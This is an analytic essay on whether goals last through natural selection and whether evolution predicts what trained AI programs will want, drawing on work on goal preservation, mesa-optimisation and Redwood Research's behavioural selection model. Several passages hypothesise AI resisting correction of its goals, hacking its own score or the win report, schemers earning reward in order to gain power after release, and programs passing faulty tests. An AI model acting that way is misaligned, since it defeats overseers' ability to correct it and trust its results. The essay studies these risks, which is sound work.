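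The first successful strings did not need such a goal either. A loop that moves bytes from one half of a joined string to the other will copy itself if it happens to start in the right place. It does not need to contain a representation of a copy or a count of the copies. If another string overwrites part of the loop, the loop may stop working. Its descendants took over the memory because each successful run left two copies where there had been one.

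## What has lasted for billions of years

In the popular description, a human being is a program that has kept one goal since early life. Biologists can test part of this by comparing very different living species, because anything they all inherited from their common ancestor must have lasted since then.

### The last common ancestor

All known cells use almost the same genetic code, make proteins with the same kind of machinery and use the molecule ATP to carry energy. This is strong evidence that they descend from a single kind of cell, which biologists call the last universal common ancestor, or LUCA. LUCA was the most recent ancestor that bacteria share with archaea, not the first living thing. Archaea are single-celled organisms that look like bacteria but are only distantly related to them.

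*The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues, 2024) estimates that LUCA lived about 4.2 billion years ago (range 4.09 to 4.33 billion). The estimate uses five pairs of genes, each of which arose when a single gene was duplicated before LUCA. LUCA passed on both copies, so every later split between species is recorded twice in each pair, and the two records should give the same date.

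The true uncertainty is probably larger than that range. *Reduced Amino Acid Substitution Matrices Find Traces of Ancient Coding Alphabets* (2025) applied a standard dating method to a group of very old enzymes and got an origin at least three billion years before the Earth formed. Two of Moody and colleagues' five pairs belong to this group. This impossible date is for the enzymes' origin, not for LUCA, but it suggests that such methods are unreliable for the earliest proteins. *Abiotic sources of fixed nitrogen sustained early ecosystems* (2026) places the split between bacteria and archaea anywhere from 4.4 to 3.5 billion years ago, so "billions of years" is right even at the latest date.

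Working out which genes LUCA had is harder, because microbes often pick up genes from distant relatives. A gene that occurs in both bacteria and archaea may come from LUCA, or it may have crossed from one group to the other much later. Weiss, Preiner and colleagues (2018), in *The last universal common ancestor*, describe how their team dealt with this in a 2016 study. They sorted 6.1 million proteins from 1,981 genomes into families, 11,093 of which occur in both groups. They kept only the 355 families that occurred in at least two major branches of each group and whose family trees separated cleanly into bacteria and archaea.

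Moody and colleagues estimated how often each gene had moved between lineages, instead of discarding the genes that had. They concluded that LUCA had about 2,600 proteins, as many as some modern bacteria, though they could assign only 399 gene families to it with reasonable confidence. Earlier estimates ranged from 80 families to 1,529. Delaye (2024) points out in *The Unfinished Reconstructed Nature of the Last Universal Common Ancestor* that the lists from different methods overlap only partly. But both studies agree that LUCA lived without oxygen and had much of the chemistry needed to live on hydrogen and carbon dioxide.

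### What has stayed the same

According to Weiss and colleagues, only about 30 genes occur in every genome, and most of them are for parts of the ribosome, which assembles proteins. Even genes that have kept the same function have changed a great deal. *Molecular function limits divergent protein evolution on planetary timescales* (Konaté, Plata and colleagues, 2019) compared enzymes that carry out 64 chemical reactions in 22 species. In the most distantly related species, enzymes for the same reaction were on average identical at only about 40 per cent of positions. Between 10 and 20 per cent of positions were the same in nearly all lineages.

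The enzymes diverged mostly in the first one or two billion years and have diverged little further in the last billion. Konaté and colleagues explain that only two to four of the twenty amino acids will usually work at a given position, so later mutations often restore an amino acid that was there before. The enzymes' function has therefore lasted better than their exact sequences.

Some functions have outlasted the parts that first performed them. Bacteria and archaea can both turn carbon dioxide into a methyl group, a step in building organic molecules, but Weiss and colleagues note that they use unrelated enzymes to do it. The main enzyme that copies a bacterium's DNA is also unrelated to the ones that copy DNA in human cells, so either LUCA copied its genes differently or at least one of the two lineages later changed its method.

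Human beings also descend from LUCA through more than one line of cells. Our cells arose when an archaeon, or a close relative of one, took in a bacterium whose descendants became mitochondria, the parts of the cell that release energy from food. Weiss and colleagues report that organisms with such cells have about three genes of bacterial origin for every one that came from archaea.

No gene that has lasted for billions of years is known to represent reproduction as an outcome. A ribosome builds whatever proteins its instructions specify, including those of a virus that will kill the cell.

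### How selection keeps copying going

A simple model shows how the ability to reproduce can last when copying is unreliable. Suppose a program can copy itself, but each new copy has a 1 per cent chance of an error that permanently destroys this ability. Suppose also that a technician keeps a single line going by copying the latest version by hand, whether or not it can still copy itself. After 1,000 copyings, the chance that the program still has the ability is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

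Now suppose the technician leaves. A working program makes two copies and a broken one makes none. If the family starts with one working program, its tenth generation will contain about 935 copies on average, of which about 9 will be broken. Those 9 will leave no copies, so the eleventh generation will come entirely from working programs, and so will the thousandth. Each copy is as likely to be faulty as before, but the family has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever dying out.

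This depends on making enough copies to make up for the faulty ones. If 60 per cent of copies were faulty, a working program that made two copies would leave an average of only 0.8 working ones, and the family would eventually die out.

Laboratory experiments have approximated both versions of the model. *Rapid Increase in frequency of gene copy-number variants during experimental evolution* describes five lines of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* that researchers bred for 50 generations while suppressing a gene that helps repair DNA. They kept each line very small, which weakens selection because a worm with harmful mutations has few rivals. Worms from the original stock averaged 464 offspring, but those in the five lines averaged 31 by the end. The lines' fitness rose again after the researchers stopped suppressing the gene and let the populations grow.

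The speed of the decline varies widely, so the 1 per cent in the model is only an illustration. In *Mutation accumulation in Tetrahymena*, researchers kept 20 lines of a single-celled pond organism going by transferring only one cell from each line every 48 hours. All 20 lines had died out after 16 transfers, but in a related species only two of 20 had.

### Traits that do not help copying

Suppose every program in the model can also print a poem, and each copy has a separate 1 per cent chance of losing this ability. A program that has lost it still makes two copies, so selection does not remove the error. On average, about 37 per cent of the programs can print the poem after 100 generations, and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000. Making more copies does not slow the decline, and the proportion falls exactly as fast as the odds did for the technician's single line.

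Bacteria can lose the new functions that biologists engineer into them. In *Designing and engineering evolutionary robust genetic circuits*, Sleight, Bartley and colleagues (2010) put a set of interacting genes into *E. coli* and found that it stopped working in fewer than 20 generations when the bacteria did not need it to survive. The same mutation repeatedly broke it by deleting the DNA between two similar stretches. When the researchers removed the similarity, the function lasted more than twice as long.

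An added function often disappears sooner than the poem would, because cells that lose it divide faster. *Genetic controllers for enhancing the evolutionary longevity of synthetic gene circuits* (2025) explains that engineered genes use ribosomes and amino acids that the cell would otherwise use to grow. If a mutant leaves 10 per cent more descendants per generation than the engineered cells, its descendants can go from one in a million to a majority in about 145 generations. In extreme cases, according to *Measuring the burden of hundreds of BioBricks defines an evolutionary limit* (2024), mutants with a broken version of the function already dominate by the time a single engineered cell has grown into a colony.

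Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but humans cannot because we carry a broken version of a gene needed to make it. The gene stopped working tens of millions of years ago in the ancestors of monkeys and apes. They presumably got enough of the vitamin from fruit and leaves, so the loss did them little harm.

### An unbroken line of ancestors

Every ancestor of every living person reproduced, in an unbroken line that goes back to the last universal common ancestor (LUCA) and beyond. Anything alive must have such a line behind it, because an organism without offspring is nobody's ancestor. A persistent goal isn't needed to explain it.

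An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. All of a living person's ancestors reproduced, whether they wanted descendants, wanted only sex, or wanted nothing at all, so the unbroken line of descent is not by itself evidence of what they wanted. It might be weak evidence if we already knew that animals with a desire for descendants left many more of them, since living animals would then be more likely to have had such ancestors. But we would need to learn that by studying animals.

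For most of this history, our ancestors could not have wanted anything in the ordinary sense. Nervous systems probably appeared about 600 million years ago, so our ancestors lived without them for roughly 3.6 of the 4.2 billion years since LUCA. Reproduction was the selection criterion all that time, but no ancestor had a brain that could represent reproduction.

An unbroken line of ancestors also does not predict that a lineage will continue. Moody and colleagues think that LUCA lived among other microbes, and that these neighbours have no known descendants today, though some of their genes may have crossed into LUCA's lineage. The neighbours had unbroken lines of ancestors too. The same is true of a woman who decides never to have children, whose line of ancestors is as long as any mother's.

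### Whether lasting is the only real goal

Jamie Freestone argues in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that self-perpetuation is the only thing that deserves to be called a goal. Freestone thinks that all goals are somewhat illusory, but that this one comes closest to being real. Anything that fails to keep itself going tends to disappear, and then it can't pursue any other goal. Self-perpetuation must therefore come first, and other apparent goals exist only because they contribute to it.

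Freestone's main example is a bacterium that lives in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid. The bacteria's glow hides the squid's silhouette from predators below, and the squid feeds the bacteria sugar. Each bacterium releases a small amount of a signalling chemical and begins to glow only when the chemical around it becomes concentrated, as it does when many bacteria crowd into the organ. Freestone is surely right that this system exists because it helped earlier bacteria survive and multiply. That is its selected function, but it does not follow that the bacteria have survival as a goal.

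Freestone admits that the main premise is "tautological". The things we still find are the things that last, but these include things that last without doing anything. The oldest known crystals on Earth, zircons from Western Australia, are about 4.4 billion years old. They have lasted longer than any animal because they are hard and chemically stable, so lasting is not enough to show that something has a goal.

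The other premise treats a condition for pursuing a goal as if it were the goal. A driver needs fuel to visit a friend, but having fuel isn't the purpose of the trip. The condition also only needs to hold until the goal is reached, so a salmon can exhaust itself spawning and then die. Freestone also lists some awkward cases, including parasites so virulent that they die out with their hosts, and the extinction of almost every species that has ever existed.

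It is also unclear what the "self" is. No bacterium in the squid is billions of years old, and most of the bacteria's proteins have probably changed at more than half of their amino acid positions since LUCA. Although the lineage has continued, no individual in it has lived long enough to hold a goal throughout.

### Agents that protect their goals

A goal could also last through goal preservation, in which an agent that has the goal acts to keep it. The agent prevents changes it can foresee, whereas selection only removes variants that have already failed. Goal preservation could work for a single agent that never copies itself.

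The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost all advanced AI systems would behave in this way, protecting their utility functions, which are the rules they use to score outcomes. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a talk on the paper, he imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The changed agent would destroy what the original one cared about, so an agent that can foresee this has a reason to prevent the change. The same reasoning applies to an agent that loves chess or anything else.

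Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, for example by giving a high score when the stored function has been set to zero. Storing the function might take so much memory that the agent would do better to delete parts it never expects to use. Or the agent might add a desire for revenge to its goals and show this to its rivals so that they believe its threats.

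*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out mathematically when the argument holds. At each step in the model, an agent gets a score between 0 and 1 and can replace its utility function. It gives less weight to later scores. The paper's example is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command, it can give itself the top score from then on, however badly it plays.

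Some invented numbers show what might happen. Suppose that the agent plays one game per step, wins 60 per cent of games when it tries and 10 per cent when it doesn't care, and gives each game 90 per cent of the weight of the one before. A score of 1 in every game is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. Everitt and colleagues describe three ways in which the agent might value the games that follow its decision:

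| Type of agent | Judges future games by | Foresees that it will play worse? | Value of using the command | Value of not using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its future utility function | makes no difference | 10 | 6 |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | no | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | its present utility function | yes | 1 | 6 |

The hedonistic agent uses the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may use the command by accident. The realistic agent leaves it alone, because it would lose most of its games if it stopped caring about winning. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out choosing perfectly will make only changes that are harmless by its original standard. Goal preservation therefore requires an agent to foresee what a change would do and judge the result by its present goal, and natural selection does neither.

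The proof applies to bad goals as well as good ones. If the designers gave the agent the wrong utility function, it would resist their attempts to correct it. If they wanted it to keep learning what to value, it might change itself to stop learning. The proof also doesn't rule out the agent cheating by altering the program that reports who won.

It also assumes that the agent never makes a poor choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents whose choices can fall slightly short of the best one. If the shortfall is at most ε and each step has γ times the weight of the one before, the greatest possible loss at step t is, up to a constant factor:

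ε ÷ γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1 ÷ (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, this bound reaches 0.1 by about step 23 and the maximum of 10 by about step 67. It grows because the agent gives distant losses so little weight that a change which will do serious harm much later can look like a tiny mistake now. This is the worst case, and many agents would do better. Tětek and colleagues also found that mistaken beliefs about the world do not cause this growing loss as long as the agent always makes the best choice given those beliefs.

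### Storing an arbitrary goal

If an agent's goals were in a file, separate from everything it learned, the agent would not have to rely on its own good judgement. Its operators, or the agent itself, could keep several copies and regularly correct any that differed from the majority.

Suppose again, as in the copying model, that each copy has a 1 per cent chance of damage between one check and the next. A single copy has a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 checks. With three copies, the chance that a majority will be intact at every check is about 74 per cent, and with five it is about 99 per cent. Unlike natural selection, this method would protect a poem just as well as an instruction to reproduce.

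The calculation assumes that damage to one copy is independent of damage to the others. But a single fire could destroy all five, and someone with access to all of them could change the goal deliberately. The agent must also keep interpreting the file the same way. Between about the seventh and tenth centuries, the Jewish scholars known as the Masoretes counted the words and letters of the Hebrew Bible so that copyists could detect mistakes. The text has changed very little since then, but readers still disagree about what it requires of them. If an agent's goals are mixed in with its knowledge and habits, there may be no separate file to protect.

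Cells do something similar with DNA. When one strand is damaged, enzymes can often repair it using the other strand as a template. But they repair whatever sequence is there, including genes that no longer work, and they miss some errors. A sequence has lasted for billions of years only where selection also removed the organisms in which it had changed too much.

The history of life is therefore good evidence that information can last for billions of years if losing it prevents copying. It gives no reason to expect the same of an arbitrary goal, which would be more like the genes that engineers add to bacteria. Engineers can make such genes last longer by making cells die without them, for example by growing the bacteria in an antibiotic that only cells with the added DNA can resist. Even then, selection preserves the resistance, but the cells may still lose the function the engineers wanted.

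But this history is not evidence that an arbitrary goal could never last. As far as we know, no organism before humans wrote down a goal and checked later copies against it, and people have been writing for only about five thousand years.

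## Whether evolution is a guide to what trained programs will want

Omohundro's book-loving agent already has a goal and tries to protect it. Engineers seldom write goals directly into today's AI systems. They train a neural network, and any goals it has come out of the training. Natural selection also produced minds whose goals nobody specified, so some researchers treat human history as a warning about what trained programs will want. Others think the two processes differ too much to support that comparison.

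### How engineers train a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. To make a language model, engineers start with random weights, give the network some text and have it assign a probability to each possible next word. A formula called the loss function scores the result, and the loss is lower when the network gave more probability to the word that came next. If the text reads "the cat sat on the mat" and the network gave "mat" a probability of 10 per cent, a common version of the loss is −ln(0.10), or about 2.30. The training software works out how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. "Mat" might now get 11 per cent, for a loss of about 2.21. This method is called gradient descent, and engineers repeat it over enormous quantities of text.

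In reinforcement learning, the network acts instead of predicting. It might play a game or answer a question. The software gives the result a numerical reward, then adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded actions more likely.

Training on a loss and training on a reward both resemble natural selection because they keep whatever does well by some measure, and nobody has to understand how it works inside. Loss and reward are selection criteria, as fitness is in nature. Buckman adds in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that, under a few assumptions, selection on average changes a trait in the direction that raises fitness most steeply. Gradient descent calculates that direction, which makes it far more efficient. It also usually changes a single network, whereas selection needs a population of variants.

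### From human beings to trained programs

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is for from what it searches for. A bottle cap, like Yudkowsky's screwdriver, has a purpose but searches for nothing. Some trained networks might be different and search through possible plans for the one that scores best by an objective of their own. Hubinger and colleagues call this the "mesa-objective", and it is a represented goal. They call the selection criterion used in training the "base objective". They write the relation between the two like this:

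θ\* = the θ that maximises the expected value of O_base(π_θ)

π_θ = the π that maximises the expected value of O_mesa(π | θ)

Here θ is a setting of the weights and π is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. In the first line, training selects the weights whose policy is best by the base objective. In the second line, the trained system follows whichever policy is best by its own objective. Training therefore selects directly for what the system does, but not for the objective that led the system to do it.

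Suppose engineers reward a program for reaching the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. A program that seeks doors and one that seeks red things will earn the same reward. They will behave differently only in a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door.

Hubinger and colleagues use human beings as their example, because people can plan but rarely do so with fitness in mind. In a footnote they call this an "evocative analogy" that they do not expect to survive intense scrutiny. They also call it, to some extent, an existence proof, because such a mismatch has happened at least once.

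Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely more heavily on the comparison. Chapter 4 of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For", according to the online *Resources for Chapter 4*. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares summarised the argument using the example of the human taste for sugar and fat, which served foragers well but misleads people now that they can make foods like Oreos. He expects something similar to happen with an AI that is helpful today and later becomes much more capable.

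Soares poses a test for anyone who thinks people maximise fitness. Someone offers to kill you now and turn your atoms into something that will spread your particular genes as effectively as those atoms can. A being that wanted only inclusive fitness would regard this as practically the best offer anyone could make, but most people would be appalled. Soares would also refuse a milder offer, in which a surgeon replaces your enjoyment of art and beautiful scenery with a module for finding safe places with plenty of food by reasoning, and makes up for any loss of attractiveness to partners.

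The test shows that fitness does not outrank everything else people care about, but they may still give it some weight, because someone who valued both their descendants and their own life could also refuse. Soares accepts that many people care a great deal about having children. But he doubts that they care whether the children have genomes, and he expects that parents would still love children who had moved their minds into silicon.

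Soares hopes it is uncontroversial that people do not maximise fitness. His separate claim about AI, which needs more argument, is that the future would not be very good if an AI valued goodness only in the way that people value fitness. His reason is that two goals can lead to similar actions in ordinary conditions but very different ones when a powerful agent pursues one of them to an extreme.

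Whether human history supports the claim about AI depends on what in biology corresponds to training, whether early humans could have had fitness as a goal, how much feedback evolution and training each give, and whether we judge humanity by its record so far or by what it may do next.

### Selecting a learner or shaping a mind

The machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope thinks the usual comparison matches training with the wrong thing. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope compares human and artificial learning at three levels:

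| What it does | In a person | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between brain cells | Weights |
| Applies it to the present situation | Activity of brain cells | Numbers the network computes as it runs |

Selection changes the genome and so affects how brains learn, but it does not pass on what any brain has learned. Gradient descent changes the weights, so its closest counterpart is the learning a brain does during one lifetime.

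If so, Pleistocene foragers and modern city dwellers are fresh copies of nearly the same learner, each trained on different experiences, rather than one system that selection trained in the first setting and released into the second. Pope expects two such copies to differ more than a single trained system would when it moves between settings. Comparing foragers with modern people would then exaggerate how much an AI's behaviour will change after training. On this view, a child likes ice cream because she has eaten it and found it rewarding, an experience no forager had, and the only lesson for AI is that a learner rewarded for doing something will tend to do similar things.

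*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a post from January 2026, develops the same point. A genome has to build a brain that works in many different surroundings. A brain that cares only about something as abstract as fitness is possible, but perhaps no genome of reasonable size could guarantee that an adult would have one. An engineer in the same position would be trying to produce a well-behaved AI just by choosing the network's architecture and general settings, without training it on any examples of good behaviour, which nobody is trying to do.

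This difference is important, though inherited tastes make it less sharp. Newborns prefer sweet liquids before they have learned anything about food, so a child's liking for ice cream doesn't come entirely from her own experience.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz draws a less comforting conclusion from Pope's point. If what people want depends so much on their experiences, what an AI wants will depend on the details of its training. Companies keep changing those details as they build more capable systems, so good behaviour in one system may be only weak evidence of how the next will behave.

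Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, prefers lifetime learning to evolution as a comparison, but he still finds a warning in evolution. In *Sharp left turn discourse* (2025), he imagines a designer called Ev who built human beings on the savannah a hundred thousand years ago and wanted them to have high inclusive fitness. Ev gave them a way of learning and some inborn drives, such as hunger and a dislike of pain. Their descendants kept learning and inventing, and came to want things Ev had not foreseen. Unlike natural selection, Ev had an intention, so it makes sense to say that Ev failed.

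Byrnes hopes that programmers can do better than Ev, but he thinks optimists often assume what they need to show. They say, correctly, that an AI with a robust motive to obey will keep that motive in new situations. He asks whether the motive is robust to begin with, or whether it will give way as the AI learns for itself and discovers new options.

Comparing training to lifetime learning instead of to evolution removes the main reason to expect a mismatch as complete as the one between what people want and reproductive fitness. A smaller mismatch is still possible. Reward signals in the brain shape what people want, but few people make those signals their aim. Someone who learned to cook because eating is pleasant may come to care more about feeding friends. People often think better of someone for such a change, but an engineer who wanted a particular result might not welcome a similar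 change in an AI.

### Whether early humans could have wanted fitness

Selection could not have attached a reward to thoughts about inclusive fitness, because early humans had no such thoughts. Pope makes this point in his reply to Yudkowsky, and Hubinger and colleagues made a similar one in 2019. Nothing early humans saw or heard revealed that DNA existed or how their actions affected its spread. To want fitness, they would have needed an inborn model of all this, and the instructions for building it would have had to fit in their DNA. An inborn concern with food or pain needs far less, because the senses already detect both.

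A language model learns from a vast amount of writing about what people value, so it can have the relevant concepts before engineers start rewarding it for good behaviour. This removes one cause of the mismatch between what evolution selected for in humans and what humans want.

A model that learns what people value will not necessarily adopt those values as its own goal. A biologist can understand inclusive fitness without trying to increase it, and a program that can predict what people will approve of could use that knowledge for some other purpose.

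A second reason for proxies applies even to an agent that has the concept. Hubinger and colleagues describe a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it should avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to work out that the injury slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A dislike of pain or a taste for fatty food spares the child such calculations and frees its brain to make better plans.

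Training might favour proxies for the same reason. One of their examples is a cleaning robot whose goal is to get as much dust as possible into its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to get dust is to clean the floor, so the robot scores well. In somebody's home, it might discover that the soil in a potted plant is a better source.

How far this applies to an AI depends on how hard it is to judge whether its answers meet its makers' goal. If the goal is politeness, a proxy would save little work, because politeness is usually clear from the answer. It is harder to judge whether an answer will be good for the reader over the next ten years, about as hard as judging whether a stubbed toe will affect fitness. If that is the goal, training could easily favour something simpler, such as whether the reader seems pleased.

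### How much feedback each process gives

An animal's success in reproducing is a very crude signal about its brain, because it accumulates over a whole lifetime and doesn't indicate which of the animal's millions of actions helped. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope roughly estimates that if a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a twenty-year generation, while selection takes a single step.

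Pope's claim that in most animals whatever an individual has learned disappears when it dies is too strong, since young songbirds learn songs from older ones and young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching their mothers. But human culture preserves far more. Pope calculates that even if it kept only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learned, it would advance about 100,000 times faster than the genes. Human abilities therefore grew enormously while the genome hardly changed.

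Soares has predicted a similar jump in AI, which he calls the "sharp left turn". An AI's abilities would suddenly extend to many new tasks, and the training that had made it behave well would not carry over to them. Pope thinks this could not happen to AI for the reason it happened to people unless a developer did three things:

- deliberately built an inner learning process whose objective did not mention human values
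- gave this process about a billion times as much optimising power as the outer one
- let it run without any supervision.

Pope compares such a developer to a car maker that uses landmines as hubcaps. The cars would explode, but other car makers would learn nothing from it.

Mowshowitz objects to all three conditions. The inner process needs only enough of an advantage to outpace the outer one, whether or not a developer creates it deliberately, and a billionfold advantage is far more than enough. Supervision doesn't have to be absent, because weak supervision can fail too. Selection still acts on human cultures, and Mowshowitz notes that monastic forms of religion used to limit their own size, but cultures now change much faster than selection can respond. He also thinks that if the company that used the landmines had built the world's best cars and dominated the market, we would learn something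 about whether to trust car makers.

Pope's conditions describe an almost exact repetition of human history, and Mowshowitz is right that something milder could also cause trouble. But Pope is right that frequent correction matters. Engineers can examine a network at any point in its training and change what they reward, while natural selection had no way to correct a particular child who was learning to want the wrong thing.

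The programmer Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* (2024) is between an optimist and a pessimist about AI. The optimist, Simplicia, blames sparse feedback for the mismatch between what humans want and reproduction. She argues that engineers can give a program as much feedback as they like, including billions of examples of the output they want. She also says that even selective breeding works fairly well, since people have bred loyal dogs.

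Doomimir, the pessimist, answers with cases in which selective breeding had unexpected results. Experimenters who selected insects for small populations got insects that ate one another's larvae, though they might have expected insects that laid fewer eggs. Breeding from the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop produced bullies that made their neighbours lay fewer. Simplicia replies that such results surprise only breeders who have not thought carefully about what they are selecting for.

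The hen example shows that more feedback helps only if it separates what the breeder wants from what merely goes along with it. Counting each hen's eggs more often would not have revealed the bullying, but measuring the whole coop's output would have penalised it. Similarly, training a program on a million mazes with red doors would not teach it whether to seek doors or red things, but adding one maze with a blue door might.

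Even a reward that makes clear what it is for sometimes fails to determine what a program will want. Hubinger and colleagues describe a room where the only way to turn on a lamp is to press a button, which lights it ten seconds later. The reward comes when the lamp lights, so anyone looking at the timing can tell that it is for light and not for pressing the button. But a program that wants light and one that wants to press the button will both press it as often as they can, so training doesn't favor one over the other.

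Engineers can install a second switch to tell the two programs apart. Selection could not prepare foragers for contraception in this way, because it cannot act on conditions that have not yet occurred. Engineers have this advantage only for the confusions they think of or discover by testing.

### Whether human beings are a failure

All this assumes that human beings turned out badly by the standard of selection. Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), argues that they are a spectacular success. He measures success roughly by the number of copies of human genes, which he puts at more than 10,000 times what would be expected for a typical great ape species. If intelligence usually led animals to stop reproducing, we might also have found the ruins of other intelligent species that died out. In his view, the complaint that people don't think about fitness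 criticises a detail of the design and ignores how well it has worked.

Cannell adds that a few people do seem to aim at having many descendants, and that old noble families cared intensely about their bloodlines. If other motives for having children failed too often, genes that encouraged this aim would become more common.

The absence of ruins is weak evidence, because we know of no other species that came close to building a civilisation. The size of the human population is better evidence, but it isn't what selection favours. A commenter on Cannell's post points out that a gene can spread by helping its bearers outbreed others even if each copy slightly reduces everyone's reproduction, as defection does in the prisoner's dilemma. Cannell replies that selection also acts between groups and species, which can protect against such genes, but the commenter thinks this kind of selection is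 much weaker.

The commenter's measure applies only to particular genes and their bearers. Humanity as a whole can't do well or badly by it, because the shares of competing genes always add up to 100 per cent. A couple who could easily raise five children but choose to have none do badly by it, however many other people there are.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* defends a more moderate version of Cannell's view. It quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that people care about love, family and children, and maybe passing on some of their traits, but not about genes specifically. The post objects that this confuses a molecule with a unit of inheritance. Extra copies of DNA in an animal's own cells would not raise its fitness, which depends on offspring that inherit its traits. Most people want there to be future people who resemble them, which is fairly close to wanting what selection favours.

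The objection is right about extra DNA, but a gap remains, because many people who want a next generation are content for others to produce it. A commenter on the post observes that people have babies at a rate far above chance but far below the most they could manage. The commenter says it is a matter of interpretation whether that counts as a match or a mismatch.

The mismatch also disappears if we describe selection differently. Davis's Simplicia suggests that selection favoured people who mated, hunted, made allies and avoided disease, and people still want to do most of these things. Kaj Sotala argues similarly in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) that if evolution is a good analogy, we should expect AIs to do what training selected them for. This is a fair description of human desires, but it should reassure engineers less than it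 seems to. If engineers reward answers that human raters like, a program that seeks such answers is doing what they selected it for, even though they may have wanted true answers.

Cannell and his critics also disagree about timing. Cannell counts what humans have achieved so far, while Yudkowsky and Soares worry about what an agent does once it gains new powers. Birth rates have fallen as people have gained control over reproduction, and people might one day give up DNA. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* replies that the fall in fertility is no more certain to continue than population growth was. Both that post and Cannell's add that nobody can cite a future extinction caused by AI as proof that humans fail by evolution's standard, because the argument is supposed to establish that AI is dangerous.

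Humanity's record so far is reassuring about AI only if there are many AIs, as there are many humans. The human population grew even though some people had no children, because others had several. Cannell has accepted that the comparison no longer holds if one AI suddenly takes over the world, which he likens to one medieval person magically gaining control of everything. He put the chance that the outcome in the human case would still score reasonably well for fitness at between 50 and 90 per cent, and agreed that similar odds for AI would mean a high risk of disaster.

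Soares agrees that selection doesn't want anything and so cannot be disappointed. He doesn't find this reassuring, because an AI might likewise conclude that human wishes are too incoherent to count as clear goals, and might not care about them anyway.

### What one example can show

Mowshowitz thinks Pope goes too far in saying that evolution provides *no* evidence about AI. If civilisation had developed slowly and steadily over millions of years, and people consciously tried to maximise their fitness, we would be at least a little reassured about AI. What actually happened should therefore make us at least a little more worried.

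This is correct as a point about probability, but it doesn't establish how much more we should worry. A reply in the discussion of *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that the increase may be tiny, because causes shared by evolution and AI training can play different roles in each. Someone could expect no trouble from AI training and still predict that natural selection would produce people who use contraception.

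We could dismiss human evolution as a guide to what AI will want if we knew all the causes of the mismatch between human desires and reproductive fitness, and knew that none of them applied to AI. One cause was probably that our ancestors had no concept of fitness, which does not apply to language models. But proxies for fitness were probably also easy to use, and a similar cause may well apply to AI. Nobody knows how much each cause contributed, so human history is still some evidence, though not much.

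Researchers now have better evidence than evolution about what trained programs will want, because they can train systems and observe how they behave in unfamiliar conditions. Evolution may have been a reasonable place to start in 2005, when nobody could study anything closer to advanced AI. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares relying on it now to estimating the casualties of the war between Russia and Ukraine from the fact that most wars cause fewer than a million, which would be absurd when there are reports from the war itself.

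The post accepts a weak form of the argument, that a process which selects things by some criterion can produce something whose goals are not to meet that criterion. One commenter thinks this was always the real argument and that evolution is only an example of it. Knowing that a system succeeds by some measure doesn't tell us how it succeeds, so we can't predict from success alone what it will do in other situations. Hubinger and colleagues' two equations lead to the same conclusion without reference to biology.

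Human beings illustrate that possibility, but we can't tell from them how often training leads to such a mismatch or how large it usually is. They are a single case, and nobody can rerun human evolution with a different selection criterion, the way an engineer can retrain a network with a different reward.

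## How to infer a program's goal from the process that selected it

Retraining a network shows what a different reward would have produced, but engineers also need to predict what the network they already have will do in new conditions. In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a method called the behavioural selection model. It is a way to infer, from how engineers decide which programs to keep, which motives a kept program could have.

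### The behavioural selection model

In this model, a trained program contains many *cognitive patterns*, which are computations that influence its actions. A pattern might be as narrow as a habit of checking for missing brackets or as broad as a desire to please the user. Training strengthens or weakens each pattern according to the results of the actions it leads to. To predict which patterns will last, a modeller draws a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The graph traces the consequences of a pattern's actions, including the pattern's continued influence on the program after its release. The patterns most likely to last are those whose actions do most to preserve that influence.

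Engineers might train a program to write code and check its code with automatic tests. Passing the tests earns a reward, which strengthens the patterns that produced the code. If the program does well enough, the company releases it, and its work may then affect events for years. What the user wanted affects the reward only if the tests can detect it.

Suppose the tests work properly on 90 tasks out of 100, but on the other 10 they contain a mistake, so that only a wrong answer will pass. A pattern that always tries to do what the user asked will earn the reward on 90 tasks. Three other kinds of motive could earn it on all 100:

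- A *fitness-seeker* wants the thing that training selects for, or something very close to it, such as the reward.
- A *schemer* wants something it can get only after release, such as long-term power, and earns the reward in order to get that far.
- A *kludge* is a patchwork of proxies, such as a liking for code that runs and a habit of copying in the expected answer when a test looks wrong.

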